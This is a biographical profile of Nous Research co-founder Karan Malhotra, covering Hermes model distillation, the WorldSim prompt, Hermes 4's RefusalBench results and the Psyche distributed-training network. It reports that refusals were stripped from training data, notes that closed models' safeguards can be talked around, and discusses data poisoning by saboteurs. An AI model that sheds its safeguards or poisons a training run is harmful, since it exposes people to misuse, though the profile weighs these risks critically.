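# Karan Malhotra, co-founder of Nous Research

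## From hobbyist fine-tuning to the founding of Nous Research

Karan Malhotra, who posts online as @karan4d, is a co-founder of Nous Research, a company that develops open AI models and agents. Malhotra and the developer Teknium led work on the company's first Hermes model in 2023, and Malhotra later made WorldSim, a simulator that runs on a language model. Nous Research says its mission is to "create and proliferate open access to intelligence". Its best-known product is now Hermes Agent, a program that carries out tasks using a model the user chooses. The company is building a version for businesses, as Dina reported in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (2026).

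A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write and answer questions. Companies such as OpenAI keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. With an open model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, the numbers that determine its output. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to favor answers that people rate highly. Companies use RLHF, among other methods, to get models to refuse certain requests.

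### From GPT-2 to the first Hermes

Malhotra gave the fullest account of how they came to this work in *Data synthesis for SOTA LLMs*, a February 2024 episode of the podcast Practical AI. The account is a founder's recollection and is imprecise about numbers, but readers can check several details against Nous's model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside a model's weights.

Malhotra started with GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with public weights. They came across a Colab notebook (a script that runs in a browser on Google's machines) and used it to fine-tune the model to write like Edgar Allan Poe and H. P. Lovecraft. They thought of using such models to learn things or automate work only later. OpenAI then released GPT-3 without its weights, so people who were used to altering their models could not alter this one. Volunteers filled some of the gap. EleutherAI,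 a research collective, released GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, and a community called KoboldAI formed to tune and run such models. Malhotra told Practical AI that these groups gave hobbyists somewhere to gather and learn, but Malhotra named no project of their own from those years.

Llama, the model family that Meta released in February 2023, changed the hobby. Malhotra said Nous would not exist without it. In March a Stanford group released Alpaca, a Llama model fine-tuned on answers generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Malhotra wondered what would happen if all the answers came from GPT-4 instead, and started generating some. At the time they were working with Open Assistant, a project of the non-profit LAION to build an open chat assistant, and had access to some processors there. Malhotra saw on Twitter that Teknium was assembling GPT-4 data in the same format, and proposed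 that the two of them pool their data and train a model.

The result was GPT4-x-Vicuna, a fine-tune of LMSYS's *Vicuna*, which was itself a version of Llama fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared. On the model card, Nous Research listed about 180,000 instructions from five collections, two of them Teknium's. Another, the Nous Research Instruct Dataset, carries the names karan4d and huemin, so Malhotra's description of "just two guys" is slightly oversimplified. Nous Research also thanked a sponsor, Redmond AI, for computing power but did not mention Open Assistant. Redmond AI and Open Assistant may have helped at different stages.

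Malhotra thought the model was okay. The two guessed that training directly on the base Llama model would work better, and that attempt became the first Hermes.

### How the distillation worked

Synthetic data consists of training examples written by a model. Distillation trains a smaller model on synthetic data from a larger one, so that the smaller model picks up some of the larger one's abilities. Malhotra compared it to an engineer with fifteen years' experience teaching a beginner only the parts that matter.

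Alpaca's format splits each example into an instruction, an optional input and an output. Suppose the instruction is "Explain this in two sentences that a twelve-year-old could follow" and the input is "Why does salt melt the ice on a road?" The developer sends both to GPT-4, which returns the output, "Salt dissolves in the thin film of water on the ice and lowers the temperature at which water freezes. If the road is warmer than that new freezing point, the ice melts." The developer repeats this across many subjects, usually having the large model invent most of the tasks too, and throws out the bad answers.

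Training then works word by word (strictly, by tokens, which are words or parts of words). The small model receives the instruction and the input and assigns a probability to every possible next word of the output. If it gives "temperature" a probability of 0.1 after "lowers the", the error at that point is −ln(0.1), about 2.3. The training program nudges the weights so that the probability rises; at 0.5 the error would be about 0.7. In symbols, the program minimises

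L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the instruction with its input and yₜ is word t of the larger model's answer. For GPT4-x-Vicuna the pair ran through the whole collection five times. Some forms of distillation have the small model match the large one's full table of probabilities. Malhotra and Teknium worked from GPT-4's finished text, which anyone with an account could buy.

This explains the insistence on GPT-4. The small model learns to reproduce the answers it is given, so better answers should produce a better model, and Malhotra judged that worth the higher price. The volunteers also had little choice about model size. They owned laptops or at best a high-end gaming card, and could not tune a model of 70 billion parameters, let alone one the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Better data was the one thing they could improve. GPT-4 was not quite the only source, however.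 Nous Research's model card for *Nous-Hermes-Llama2-13b*, the next Hermes, which reused the first one's data, describes the training material as "almost entirely" GPT-4 output.

Malhotra could not remember exactly how much data there was and guessed at least 50,000 examples, maybe 100,000. The card for the first model, Nous Research's *Nous-Hermes-13b*, lists over 300,000 and is the better source for the size of the training set. Malhotra was most likely thinking of the examples the collaborators had generated themselves. Teknium later released *OpenHermes-13B*, a version with fully public data that used 242,000 entries, and Malhotra explained on the podcast that some of the original Hermes data had never been released. The two training sets differ by roughly 60,000 examples, which is close to the lower end of Malhotra's guess, but this is only suggestive because Teknium also filtered the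 public set.

According to the same card, Teknium and Karan4D led both the fine-tuning and the data curation, which is the firmest evidence for Malhotra's part in Hermes. The card also describes the model as rivalling GPT-3.5-turbo across a variety of tasks, but this claim calls for some caution because the developers were evaluating their own work. Malhotra said that neither he nor Teknium knew what a benchmark was when they released the model, and that strangers accused them of training on the test questions because the scores looked too good. The later models won recognition from outsiders. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5* that the Hermes series had an excellent reputation and often ranked high on leaderboards, but he named only Teknium as the developer.

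### Two people become forty

"Nous", Greek for intellect, was at first only a label for the collaboration. When people began asking to join, the founders opened a private Discord server, which grew from about ten members to around forty. Malhotra remembered a teenage prodigy who had not yet been to college, people in their thirties with jobs at large technology firms, and someone older who had already sold a company. Most members knew one another only by username and profile picture.

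The group split into four areas. The data synthesis group looked for new ways to generate and format examples, the training group worked on fine-tuning and new architectures, and the agents group built tools that could act on their own. The fourth area was simulation, which Malhotra described to Practical AI as a prediction about where the field was heading. Each area was supposed to build on the one before. Simulation had produced little by February 2024, but Malhotra's best-known work soon came from it.

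Nous was fairly guarded for an open-source collective. Newcomers saw perhaps two channels. Those who showed commitment received a developer role and access to more channels, and proven contributors could join the channels for a particular area. Malhotra's reason for these limits was that unreleased research needed protecting until publication.

Malhotra said they had not been involved with the Hermes models since the first, and called the series Teknium's "baby". They also claimed "no hand" in YaRN, a method that lets a model handle longer inputs, and credited it to Jeffrey Quesnelle, Bowen Peng, Enrico Shippole and EleutherAI. The model cards support the statement about Hermes but suggest it is slightly too modest. The second Hermes, which Nous Research dates to 21 July 2023, is credited to Teknium and Emozilla, Quesnelle's online name, but it used exactly the same dataset as the first,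 which Malhotra had helped to curate.

### Four co-founders and two founding dates

Quesnelle described how they joined the group in *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind* (2025). They were writing a program for choose-your-own-adventure stories and kept running into the limit on how much text a model could take in. Llama receives a number for each word's position and was trained only on numbers up to 2,048. Quesnelle tried halving the numbers, so that word 4,000 was numbered 2,000, and the model could handle the longer text. They posted the trick on Reddit, where Peng, who had been working on something more advanced, got in touch. After another post on Twitter, Teknium invited Quesnelle to a private Discord server of about thirty researchers, which became the Nous server. Within weeks of the first Hermes, Quesnelle was helping to lead the second.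 They co-founded the company but were not part of the original collaboration.

The fourth name, Shivani Mitra, is harder to account for. The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* lists Quesnelle, Malhotra, "Ryan Teknium" and Mitra as the founders, as does 茄子's *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿*, a Chinese report from July 2026. Neither explains what Mitra did. Both were following a TechCrunch story about a funding round, so their lists may have the same source. Malhotra's podcast account of the early months does not mention Mitra.

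As for the date, Malhotra described Nous to Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*, as a volunteer group that began in 2022. Dina, whose article draws on a note by the chief executive, Dillon Rolnick, has 2023, as does The Block. The podcast account fits only the later year, at least for the name: Malhotra and Teknium adopted it for work on GPT-4 data in Alpaca's format, and neither GPT-4 nor Alpaca was public before March 2023. The edit history of Nous Research's *GPT4-x-Vicuna-13b-fp16* begins on 6 May 2023, when Teknium opened the repository, and karan4d uploaded the model the next day. (The hosting site, Hugging Face, lets owners move repositories between accounts, so these dates are firmer for the model than for the name.)

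茄子 reconciles the two years by tracing the company to an open-source community in 2022 and dating its formal founding to 2023. That is probably about right if "community" means the looser circles the future members already belonged to. Neither Malhotra nor Quesnelle mentions a group calling itself Nous in 2022, and even in Schwartz's account the volunteers start by tinkering with Llama and Mistral, which both date from 2023. In February 2024 Malhotra still said Nous had become a company "very recently".

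### The case for open models, and against

Malhotra's argument for open models goes back to GPT-2's successor, which was available only through a closed server. On the podcast, they said they wanted people to be able to run a model at home, offline, on a phone if need be, and to modify it freely. They also thought small models were worth studying in their own right, because so much about them remained unsolved and what researchers learned would carry over to larger ones.

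Malhotra also wanted to keep GPT-4's knowledge but drop the refusals that RLHF had trained into it, so that users could discuss subjects OpenAI's models refused to discuss. The developers deleted refusals and phrases like "As an AI language model" from the training examples. Nous Research warned on the GPT4-x-Vicuna model card that the underlying Vicuna model still had OpenAI's "censorship". This was a further reason to start again from base Llama, which had not been trained to refuse in that way.

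The obvious objection is that a model that stops refusing novelists and nurses also stops refusing fraudsters. OpenAI can watch for abuse, close an account or patch a model, but the makers of an open model cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Malhotra did not address this on Practical AI, but did say that anyone with the right words could get around the safeguards of even the most restricted closed models, which is a partial answer. If so, the refusals were mostly inconveniencing honest users. That argument has some merit for a 13-billion-parameter model in 2023, which was weaker than the GPT-4 it had learned from. But it does not address the inability to recall weights, and it gets weaker as open models become more capable and closed ones harder to trick.

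The way Hermes was made is also in some tension with the ideal of independence. It was built on Meta's base model and trained on examples generated by OpenAI's product, as Malhotra readily acknowledged. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its output to develop competing models, which raises the question of whether Hermes violated them.

Malhotra mainly replied that Nous gave its models away and did not plan to profit from GPT-4 output. Malhotra advised others against selling such models, out of respect for what OpenAI had spent, and said Nous was learning techniques that it could later apply to models with more permissive terms, such as Mistral's. They also doubted that OpenAI would enforce the rule, because a lawsuit would force it to "open their books" and they suspected that the large companies had trained on copyrighted material themselves. As an example, they cited Google's chatbot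 Bard, which had reportedly told users that OpenAI made it. A chatbot's statement about its own origins is poor evidence, since the web was by then full of ChatGPT's text. Google denied having trained on OpenAI's output, and as far as Malhotra could see, OpenAI did nothing beyond a complaint from its chief executive on Twitter. Malhotra offered these views as personal opinion and said Nous held no position.

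None of this quite settles whether Nous had breached the agreement. The terms concerned competition, and a free model can compete with a paid one. Whether OpenAI would sue is a separate matter. Giving the models away also left the commercial risk with whoever built on them. Malhotra said that if someone made a product from a Nous model, good for them, but Nous did not take on the liability. The podcast's co-host Daniel Whitenack, who runs the AI company Prediction Guard, had opened the episode by describing a recent visit to a client, where the prototypes ran partly on a Nous model.

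## WorldSim and Malhotra's work on model behavior

In March 2024 Malhotra made WorldSim, a prompt that gets a chat model to behave like a computer running a simulated universe. The model was Claude 3, which the AI company Anthropic had released earlier that month. Nous Research dates the prompt to 15 March and its own WorldSim program to 23 March. Malhotra soon demonstrated WorldSim at the San Francisco office of Replicate, a company that hosts AI models. The fullest transcript is in *This World Does Not Exist*, an April 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast.

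### The assistant as one character among many

Malhotra began with base models, which continue whatever kind of text they are given, such as tweets or forum posts. To do this well for every kind of text, a base model has to learn a lot about how things behave, such as that a ball thrown into the air comes down. Malhotra called this knowledge a model of the world, and called the text the base model produces a simulation of an imagined world.

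Fine-tuning then teaches the model to play a helpful assistant and to stop when the assistant's turn is over. Malhotra said the assistant is only one of the characters the model can play, "something drummed up by the weights". The simulator is whatever can play all of the characters, and settings too. If the text so far looks like a terminal session, the most likely continuation is whatever the computer would print next. Malhotra said much of this view came from other people.

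### From a terminal to a simulated Twitter

In a terminal, or command line, the user types commands such as "list the files in this folder" and the computer prints the results. Malhotra gave Claude a system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) and some opening lines in the form of a terminal session, and Claude wrote the rest of the session.

Anthropic had unintentionally helped with the wording. Its researcher Amanda Askell had published and explained Claude 3's system prompt on Twitter, as Willison noted on 7 March 2024 in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*. The prompt is in the third person and opens, "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic." Malhotra took this as a sign that Askell, too, saw the assistant as a character distinct from the simulator. He may be right, but a company could choose the third person for more ordinary reasons.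 The Decoder found in *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* that the prompt mostly followed common practice.

The session began with ordinary folders for documents, downloads and pictures. Malhotra typed the command for changing folders again to see what would happen. Claude made up an administrator's password, entered it and revealed a folder of "hidden truths". Malhotra, who had asked for none of this, ignored it and typed that the system should contain a folder called "companies". Claude filled it with Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Anthropic's folder contained a classified folder, which held a program called WorldSim.

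When Malhotra ran the program, Claude printed a welcome message and a list of commands for creating, changing and destroying things. Malhotra created a universe, which Claude's output described as having physical laws and the potential for life. Malhotra then created Twitter but forgot to specify when, so Claude created it at the same moment as the universe. By the time cave-dwelling humans appeared, after 100,000 steps, the site had existed for 4.5 billion years without a tweet. The humans started to join, and flame wars broke out immediately.

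Malhotra could also query the inhabitants. A simulated Elon Musk posted a cryptic message about the cryptocurrency Dogecoin, and the simulated markets moved. "I don't expect these numbers to be right," Malhotra told the audience, adding that nobody else should either. The figure of 4.5 billion years, for example, is about the age of the Earth, and the universe is roughly three times as old.

Malhotra suggested one practical use, simulating focus groups. They set up an imaginary group of cloak experts, who found a cloak fashionable "in a dark, avant-garde way". Malhotra argued that real market data would make such answers more accurate. That may be true, but Malhotra did not compare the simulated group with a real one, so a user can't tell whether its fluent answers are accurate.

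### Claude 3, GPT-4 and the complaint about RLHF

Malhotra preferred Claude 3 for this because GPT-4 was hard to steer away from its assistant character. With GPT-4, they said, the assistant "just pops up in your face" and the user has to command, trick or lie to the model to get past it. With Claude 3, kind coaxing was enough to move the assistant into the background.

They attributed the difference to training. OpenAI had relied heavily on RLHF, while Anthropic used a "constitutional" method, in which a model criticizes and revises its answers according to written principles. Malhotra thought this left Claude able to question those principles in conversation. The transcript is garbled here, but Malhotra seems to have said that Anthropic had not applied so much RLHF that the model was "traumatized into just being the assistant all the time". The complaint behind the first Hermes model was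 mostly about refusals. The objection here is broader, that RLHF reduces a model to one voice even when nobody is asking for anything forbidden.

Other users had the same impression of the two models. Latent Space's episode page, *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI*, describes Claude 3 as "less nerfed" than GPT-4 Turbo. Still, it is doubtful that RLHF alone explains the difference. According to the same page, Jonas Degrave of DeepMind built an imaginary computer inside ChatGPT not long after its launch, and ChatGPT was an RLHF model from the start. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning, some of it from human preferences, and the two companies' models differed in many other ways. Malhotra is an experienced user and may well be right about how the models felt to use, but his comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference.

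### Did Malhotra reach the simulator directly?

Malhotra spoke of interacting with the simulator directly, but qualified this with "or at least what I like to consider directly" and described reaching "some face of it". They also called WorldSim "just a cool prompt", though it did much more than its technical simplicity would suggest.

An obvious objection is that a fluent imagined terminal reveals nothing about the system running it. Claude only received and returned text. It had no access to Anthropic's files, so the classified folder and the program inside it were fictional. An AI agent with access to a real terminal is different, because the computer itself produces the output. WorldSim's name is further evidence of the fiction, since it ended in ".exe", which marks a Windows program, while the session used the kind of commands found on Linux and Macs. This mismatch caused no problems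 because no real computer was running the commands. When someone pointed it out on Twitter, Malhotra cheerfully replied that they were a prompt engineer and it was working.

Malhotra also said that anyone who made their own WorldSim would probably get a totally different result. If the terminal revealed something hidden, people should keep finding the same things. Malhotra used an interface called Command Loom, which let them regenerate a reply, save a conversation, or go back to any point and continue differently. This is useful for exploring, but it means the saved session may have been the best of several.

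Another, simpler explanation is that Claude was still being a helpful assistant and played a terminal because the user evidently wanted one. Malhotra half suggested this when explaining the hidden truths folder, saying that Claude "kind of gets my intentions" and could tell that Malhotra wanted to see something. A reader can't tell from a transcript alone whether Claude had stopped acting as an assistant or was an assistant playing a role, and the same weights would produce the text in either case.

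Better evidence supports the more modest claim that the assistant is a character a model learns. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) left the system prompt of their largest model empty and asked the model who it was. It replied as a person with amnesia, looking around in confusion and asking where it was. This is a single example, and Nous had trained the model on a fair amount of role-play, but it shows that a chat model need not default to the assistant when the prompt doesn't specify a character. It also suggests that Malhotra's phrasing needs correcting, because fine-tuning changes the weights, and how likely a model is to play the assistant therefore depends on the weights as well as the prompt.

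### How WorldSim spread

Malhotra posted the system prompt and opening commands on Twitter, as @karan4d, so that anybody could repeat the session, and told the audience at Replicate to search for them there. Malhotra said they had shared their own version so that everyone would have the same commands.

Other programmers picked it up within days. On 19 March, tmc (2024) released *worldsim*, a small program for opening the imaginary terminal from a real one, with a "hat tip" to a @karan4d post. The post's Twitter number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to about 8 p.m. on 15 March in California, which agrees with Nous's date for the prompt. Malhotra thus used the account to publish working material as well as to talk about it, and he also got corrections there, as with the ".exe".

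The best-known offshoot is WebSim, which replaces the terminal with a web browser. The user types in any address, real or invented, and Claude writes a page to fit it. When the user clicks a link on that page, Claude writes another. Rob Haisfield, one of WebSim's founders, told Latent Space that they learned about this style of prompting from Malhotra's demonstration and met their co-founder through Malhotra at a hackathon. WebSim began as a one-day hackathon project. Malhotra inspired it, but Haisfield did not say that Malhotra helped build it.

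WebSim also avoids part of the objection to WorldSim. Its websites are imaginary, but Claude writes them in code that the browser actually runs, so some of the tools on them work. One user had it make a Windows 95-style drawing program in which people could draw and save pictures.

It is unclear whether WorldSim still runs. Nous Research offered it on its *Simulators* page in July 2025, alongside later experiments. The company's list of releases still included the simulator and the original prompt in October 2026, but that list covers everything it has released since 2023, so being listed doesn't mean the site works.

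### An earlier simulation game

WorldSim may not have been Malhotra's first simulator. *Towards a Holodeck-style Simulation Game* (Shams, Summers-Stay et al., 2023) described Infinitia, a game that generates a world from a one-phrase description. Language models gave its characters families, memories and daily routines. At the end of each day the characters reflected on what had happened, which could change their personalities. Players could interview a character, or use a command called "Word-of-God" to act as its subconscious and tell it what to do.

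The last of the six authors is a Karan Malhotra. All six list a company called Webaverse as their affiliation, and the paper doesn't mention Nous or @karan4d, so the evidence that this is the same person is circumstantial, though fairly strong. The paper is dated September 2023, when Nous was still a group of volunteers who mostly had other work. The paper's team planned to replace ChatGPT with their own fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and Nous was making such models at the time.

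Shams and colleagues also complained that the models' alignment training made the characters "rarely rebellious or rude to each other", and so less believable. They were more even-handed about this than Malhotra was at Replicate, acknowledging that the same training made the game suitable for all audiences. They wanted a model free enough to give the characters a will of their own but aligned enough to keep the darker parts of its training data from surfacing.

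### Model behavior in Hermes 3 and Hermes 4

WorldSim got another company's model to play different parts, but Nous could also train its own models to do so more readily. Hermes 3, released in August 2024, was designed to adopt whatever role and outlook the system prompt described. Teknium and colleagues removed refusals from its training data and used about 24 million of the 390 million tokens for role-play. They argued that safeguards belong in the systems people build around a model rather than in the model. That suits a business that runs Hermes behind its own filters, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out.

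The Hermes 3 report does not list Malhotra among its three authors, which fits Malhotra's statement earlier that year that they had left the series to Teknium. The next report, *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025), lists nine authors, with Malhotra last and @karan4d beside the name. It does not describe each author's contribution.

Nous Research announced Hermes 4 as "user-aligned" and "unencumbered by censorship". To measure this, the team built RefusalBench, a test of 166 prompts covering 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply was a refusal. Models scored by answering in 29 categories and by refusing in the other three: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The results are averages over five runs. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its thinking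 before it answered.

| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 |

Nous built the largest Hermes 4 on the same foundation as Llama 3.1, and Nous's training more than doubled Llama 3.1's score. The smallest Hermes 4, built on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, reached 74.3 with reasoning.

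The total counts some refusals as well as answers, so it is not the share of requests that a model answered. If the prompts were spread evenly over the categories, a model that refused everything would score about 9 and a model that refused nothing about 91. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored below 9, so either the spread was uneven or it answered some requests that it should have refused. The total also doesn't show how well Hermes 4 did in the three protected categories, which would matter most to a worried reader. The judge looked for refusals, so a useless answer counted as much as a good one.

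Hermes 4 answers readily, but it was weaker at following precise instructions. On IFEval, which tests this skill, the largest Hermes 4 scored 81.5 with reasoning, while four comparable open models scored between 90 and 92. It did better on creative writing and on a test of emotional understanding, where it finished one point behind DeepSeek's R1. Sam Paech, who created those two tests, independently verified the results.

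The part of the report closest to WorldSim is a set of informal experiments on character. Teknium and colleagues gave several models the same prompts, including role-play, political analysis and conversations with a distressed user. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often interrupted their replies with reminders that they were AI systems, whereas Hermes 4 tended to stay in character. R1 often narrated the scene like the host of a fantasy game instead of playing the part. The team then added a system prompt against flattery. Most models only became less polite, but Hermes 4 deliberately steered away from deference in its written reasoning.

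In the last experiment, the team changed the label that introduces the model's turn from "assistant" to "me". With a suitable system prompt, Hermes 4 often began to write in the first person as a peer, with fewer disclaimers. This is a neat small test of Malhotra's idea, because changing the one word that tells the model which character is speaking visibly changed its replies. But the team published sample replies without counts or scores, so readers can't check how often this happened.

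Malhotra may have worked on these experiments, having talked about the same subject for more than a year and being a new name on the report. But Hermes 3 already responded strongly to its system prompt, and Malhotra was not an author of that report, so Nous's interest in the subject did not depend on Malhotra alone. Latent Space introduced Malhotra as chief executive in 2024, the Hermes 4 report lists its authors without titles, and Yang (2026), in *Hermes Co-Founder on Building an AI Agent That Improves Itself*, used only "co-founder". None of the three mentions a post in charge of model behavior. The firmest evidence of Malhotra's work in this area is WorldSim, along with a shared credit for Hermes 4.

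In August 2026, Malhotra talked to Yang about why AI models now sound alike and how to stop them from telling users "you're absolutely right". According to Yang, Malhotra hardly notices a change in personality when they switch the model behind Hermes Agent, because the agent has built up so much context about them. In 2024, the choice between Claude 3 and GPT-4 had mattered a great deal to them. Accumulated context may now do much of what the WorldSim prompt did, but switching models would also make less difference if the models really have become so alike.

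## Malhotra's role as Nous Research raised money and grew

By the time Malhotra spoke to Practical AI in February 2024, the volunteers had incorporated as a C corporation, the usual legal form for an American startup that takes outside investors. They had raised their first money, $5.2 million, on 10 January 2024. CypherHunter's *Nous Research raised $5.2 million in a Seed funding round* lists Distributed Global and OSS Capital as the lead investors. The smaller backers included Balaji Srinivasan, a former executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, and people from the AI companies Together AI, Glaive AI and Etched.

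Malhotra told Practical AI that having a corporate side brought a change "in attitude and pressures", but that Nous would not let it hinder the open-source work. He said the company would keep releasing open models indefinitely and was not looking to make "a closed Hermes". It would instead build tools that made people's open Hermes models more effective and were good enough "that you may want to pay for that tool".

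This was one founder's statement of intent on a podcast, and "not really looking to" is weaker than a promise. The statement was also about models, the only products then called Hermes, and it left Nous free to charge for tools.

Nous appears to have raised about $15 million more in seed funding before its next big round, based on the total of around $20 million that Schwartz reported. It also launched the Nous Portal, through which it charges for access to models running on its servers. Nous Research's *Updates & Announcements* dates the portal to 12 March 2025.

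### Why Malhotra wanted a blockchain

Six weeks later Nous announced a $50 million Series A, almost all of it from Paradigm, a crypto venture capital firm. Paradigm had started looking at AI after the crypto exchange FTX, one of its investments, collapsed in 2022, and Nous was its largest AI investment. Nous then had twenty-odd people and planned to spend much of the money on computing power. Malhotra explained the plan to Schwartz.

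An anonymous source told Schwartz that the round gave Nous a "token valuation" of $1 billion. A token is a unit of cryptocurrency, and a token valuation is the price investors pay for each token, or for the right to a future one, multiplied by the number of tokens the project plans to issue. It differs from the value of the company's shares. Nous's figure was especially hypothetical because, according to Malhotra, the team had not decided whether to reward users with its own token or with the existing currency of Solana, its chosen blockchain.

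A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can rewrite it. Malhotra's case for using one began with a technical result. When several machines train a model together in the ordinary way, each works on a different slice of the text and then sends the others its proposed change to every weight. For a model with 15 billion weights, at two bytes each, that is about 30 gigabytes per step. Over a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, the sending alone would take 40 minutes per step, or ten months over 11,000 steps. Data centers avoid this delay by using very fast links between machines that sit side by side.

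Nous's method, DisTrO, reduces the amount of data the machines have to exchange. Nous Research's *Nous Blog* reports a reduction of several orders of magnitude, and even a thousandfold cut would bring those 40 minutes down to 2.4 seconds. In December 2024 Nous tested the method on a model of this size for 11,000 steps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025). Diederik Kingma, a member of OpenAI's founding team, collaborated on the research. Schwartz does not credit Malhotra with any of this work.

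Training one model across distant machines requires people to supply those machines. Malhotra wanted to pay people for the use of their idle processors, "less as a donation but more as a transaction". This is slightly odd coming from a founder of Nous, which volunteers had built on donated computing power. But a large training run needs far more hardware for far longer than a 13-billion-parameter fine-tune does, and it seems reasonable to doubt that volunteers would pay for the electricity themselves.

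Volunteers have little to gain from faking work, but paid participants can send back random numbers and collect the money. A saboteur could do more harm by sending changes that teach the model something false, which is called data poisoning. Malhotra said the crypto layer discourages bad actors. Schwartz explained this using Byzantine fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep working correctly when some of its parts fail or send false information. Blockchains have this property, so their computers can agree on one record as long as the unreliable ones remain a minority, often less than a third.

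Schwartz doubted that Nous could fully prevent poisoning while staying as efficient as a single data center. That doubt seems right, because the computers on a blockchain can agree on who sent a change and when without establishing whether the change is poisoned. SiliconANGLE described a more modest benefit, a complete audit trail that might help Nous detect tampering, but somebody still has to examine it.

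The surest check is to have a second machine repeat the work, which takes more computing power. If a network repeats one batch in twenty, the computing required rises by about 5%. Someone who fakes a hundred batches then has less than a 1% chance of escaping every check, so losing the payment is a serious deterrent. But someone who slips in a single poisoned batch escapes 19 times out of 20 and may not care about the payment. Repeating every batch would catch that person too, if the second machine is honest, but half the network would then be used only for checking. Payment and spot checks therefore work well against cheats who want money but less well against saboteurs, who are the people Malhotra's claim about safety most needs to cover.

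Nous planned to start with participants who had access to data centers, although the method also works on consumer hardware. This would probably have made cheating easier to manage. It also delayed the part of the idea Malhotra cared about most, which was having ordinary people contribute to a large model.

Malhotra told Schwartz that AI researchers distrusted crypto because there is "a lot of room for grift", and that Nous, as "a very serious research lab", did not want the association to bog it down. Malhotra said the founders were "crypto native" but had hesitated to add a blockchain until the research on distributed training succeeded. The hesitation can't have been about crypto in general, because Metacast's *Nous Research* (2024) lists a March 2024 podcast in which Quesnelle discussed Nous's work on Bittensor, a crypto network that pays participants for machine-learning work.

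Malhotra also called the blockchain "really the only way" to make such a large and democratic training run possible. That is too strong, because a company could pay contributors by bank transfer and keep its own records of who did what. With a blockchain, though, contributors don't have to trust Nous to keep those records honestly, and small payments can cross borders easily. Those are real advantages for a project meant to have no central owner.

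### What became of Psyche and the token

The network was called Psyche. On the day of the funding announcement, SiliconANGLE wrote that Nous had recently released it, while Malhotra told Schwartz that the team was still building the product and would not give a release date. Malhotra was in a better position to know, and SiliconANGLE probably mistook an announcement for a launch.

Psyche went ahead in some form. Nous Research describes it as open infrastructure that spreads training across underused hardware and coordinates the work on Solana, as planned. The company posted about the network's future directions on 9 October 2025. It later released Hermes 4.3 under the heading "Local Intelligence Globally Trained", which suggests that the network had helped train a Hermes model by then. A Nous Research product index from after the release of Hermes Agent still includes Psyche.

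The posts listed on Nous's blog up to the October 2026 funding round include no announcement of a token. Malhotra had left the choice of currency open in April 2025, and Nous does not seem to have said publicly what it decided. It may have dropped the idea of a token or only postponed it.

### Hermes Agent and the $90 million round

Product Hunt's *Nous Research* dates the launch of Hermes Agent to 26 February 2026. Users can give the agent tasks in a terminal or through an app such as Telegram, Slack or WhatsApp. The agent remembers earlier projects, and as it works it writes down "skills" that it can reuse on similar tasks. A desktop version followed on 3 June.

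Dillon Rolnick, not Malhotra, presented the Hermes agent to the press. In an interview on 4 March, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Nous Research launches Hermes agent and hackathon* (2026), Rolnick pitched the agent to people who didn't want to pay more than a few dollars a day for Anthropic's Claude. Nous was running a hackathon to find out what people used the agent for, and planned to fine-tune open models for those uses. The agent was fairly close to what Malhotra had sketched in 2024, a tool that makes open models more useful, except that the agent itself was free.

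Nous has also published a large test in which Hermes Agent reorganized its own source code, using 1,393 subordinate agents over about nineteen active hours. The agents cut the Python code, excluding tests, by 34.4% and used roughly $19,300 worth of model time. Nous estimated that people would have charged between $150,000 and $1.8 million for the job. That is a rough estimate, but even its low end is nearly eight times what Nous spent.

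Investors noticed the agent's popularity. In July 2026 The Block, citing TechCrunch, reported that Nous was finalizing a round of at least $75 million led by Robot Ventures. Rolnick announced in October that the round had raised $90 million. Dina lists Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft's venture fund M12, Union Square Ventures, Y Combinator and Menlo Ventures among the other investors. Including earlier rounds, Nous has raised about $160 million.

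The Wall Street Journal reported a valuation of $1.5 billion, while Nous gave none. This figure may not be comparable to the $1 billion valuation of 2025, because the earlier valuation was for tokens and reports of the later one do not mention them.

Nous said that people had cloned Hermes Agent more than 24 million times, and the Journal reported more than 22 million downloads since February. Neither number is a count of users. A clone is a copy of the source code. One person can make dozens, and automated systems often make a new one every time they run a test. A download can also be a repeat or an update. Nous also estimated that the agent accounts for about 2.5% of all the tokens (pieces of text, not currency) that language models process worldwide. That would be remarkable for a company of its size, but it is an internal estimate, and the worldwide total is hard to know.

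### Did the company keep to what Malhotra said in 2024?

So far it mostly has. Nous released Hermes Agent under the permissive MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. Nous could license future versions differently, but it could not take back the copies people already have. In 2024 Malhotra expected to give away models and charge for tools, so releasing a tool for free goes further than that.

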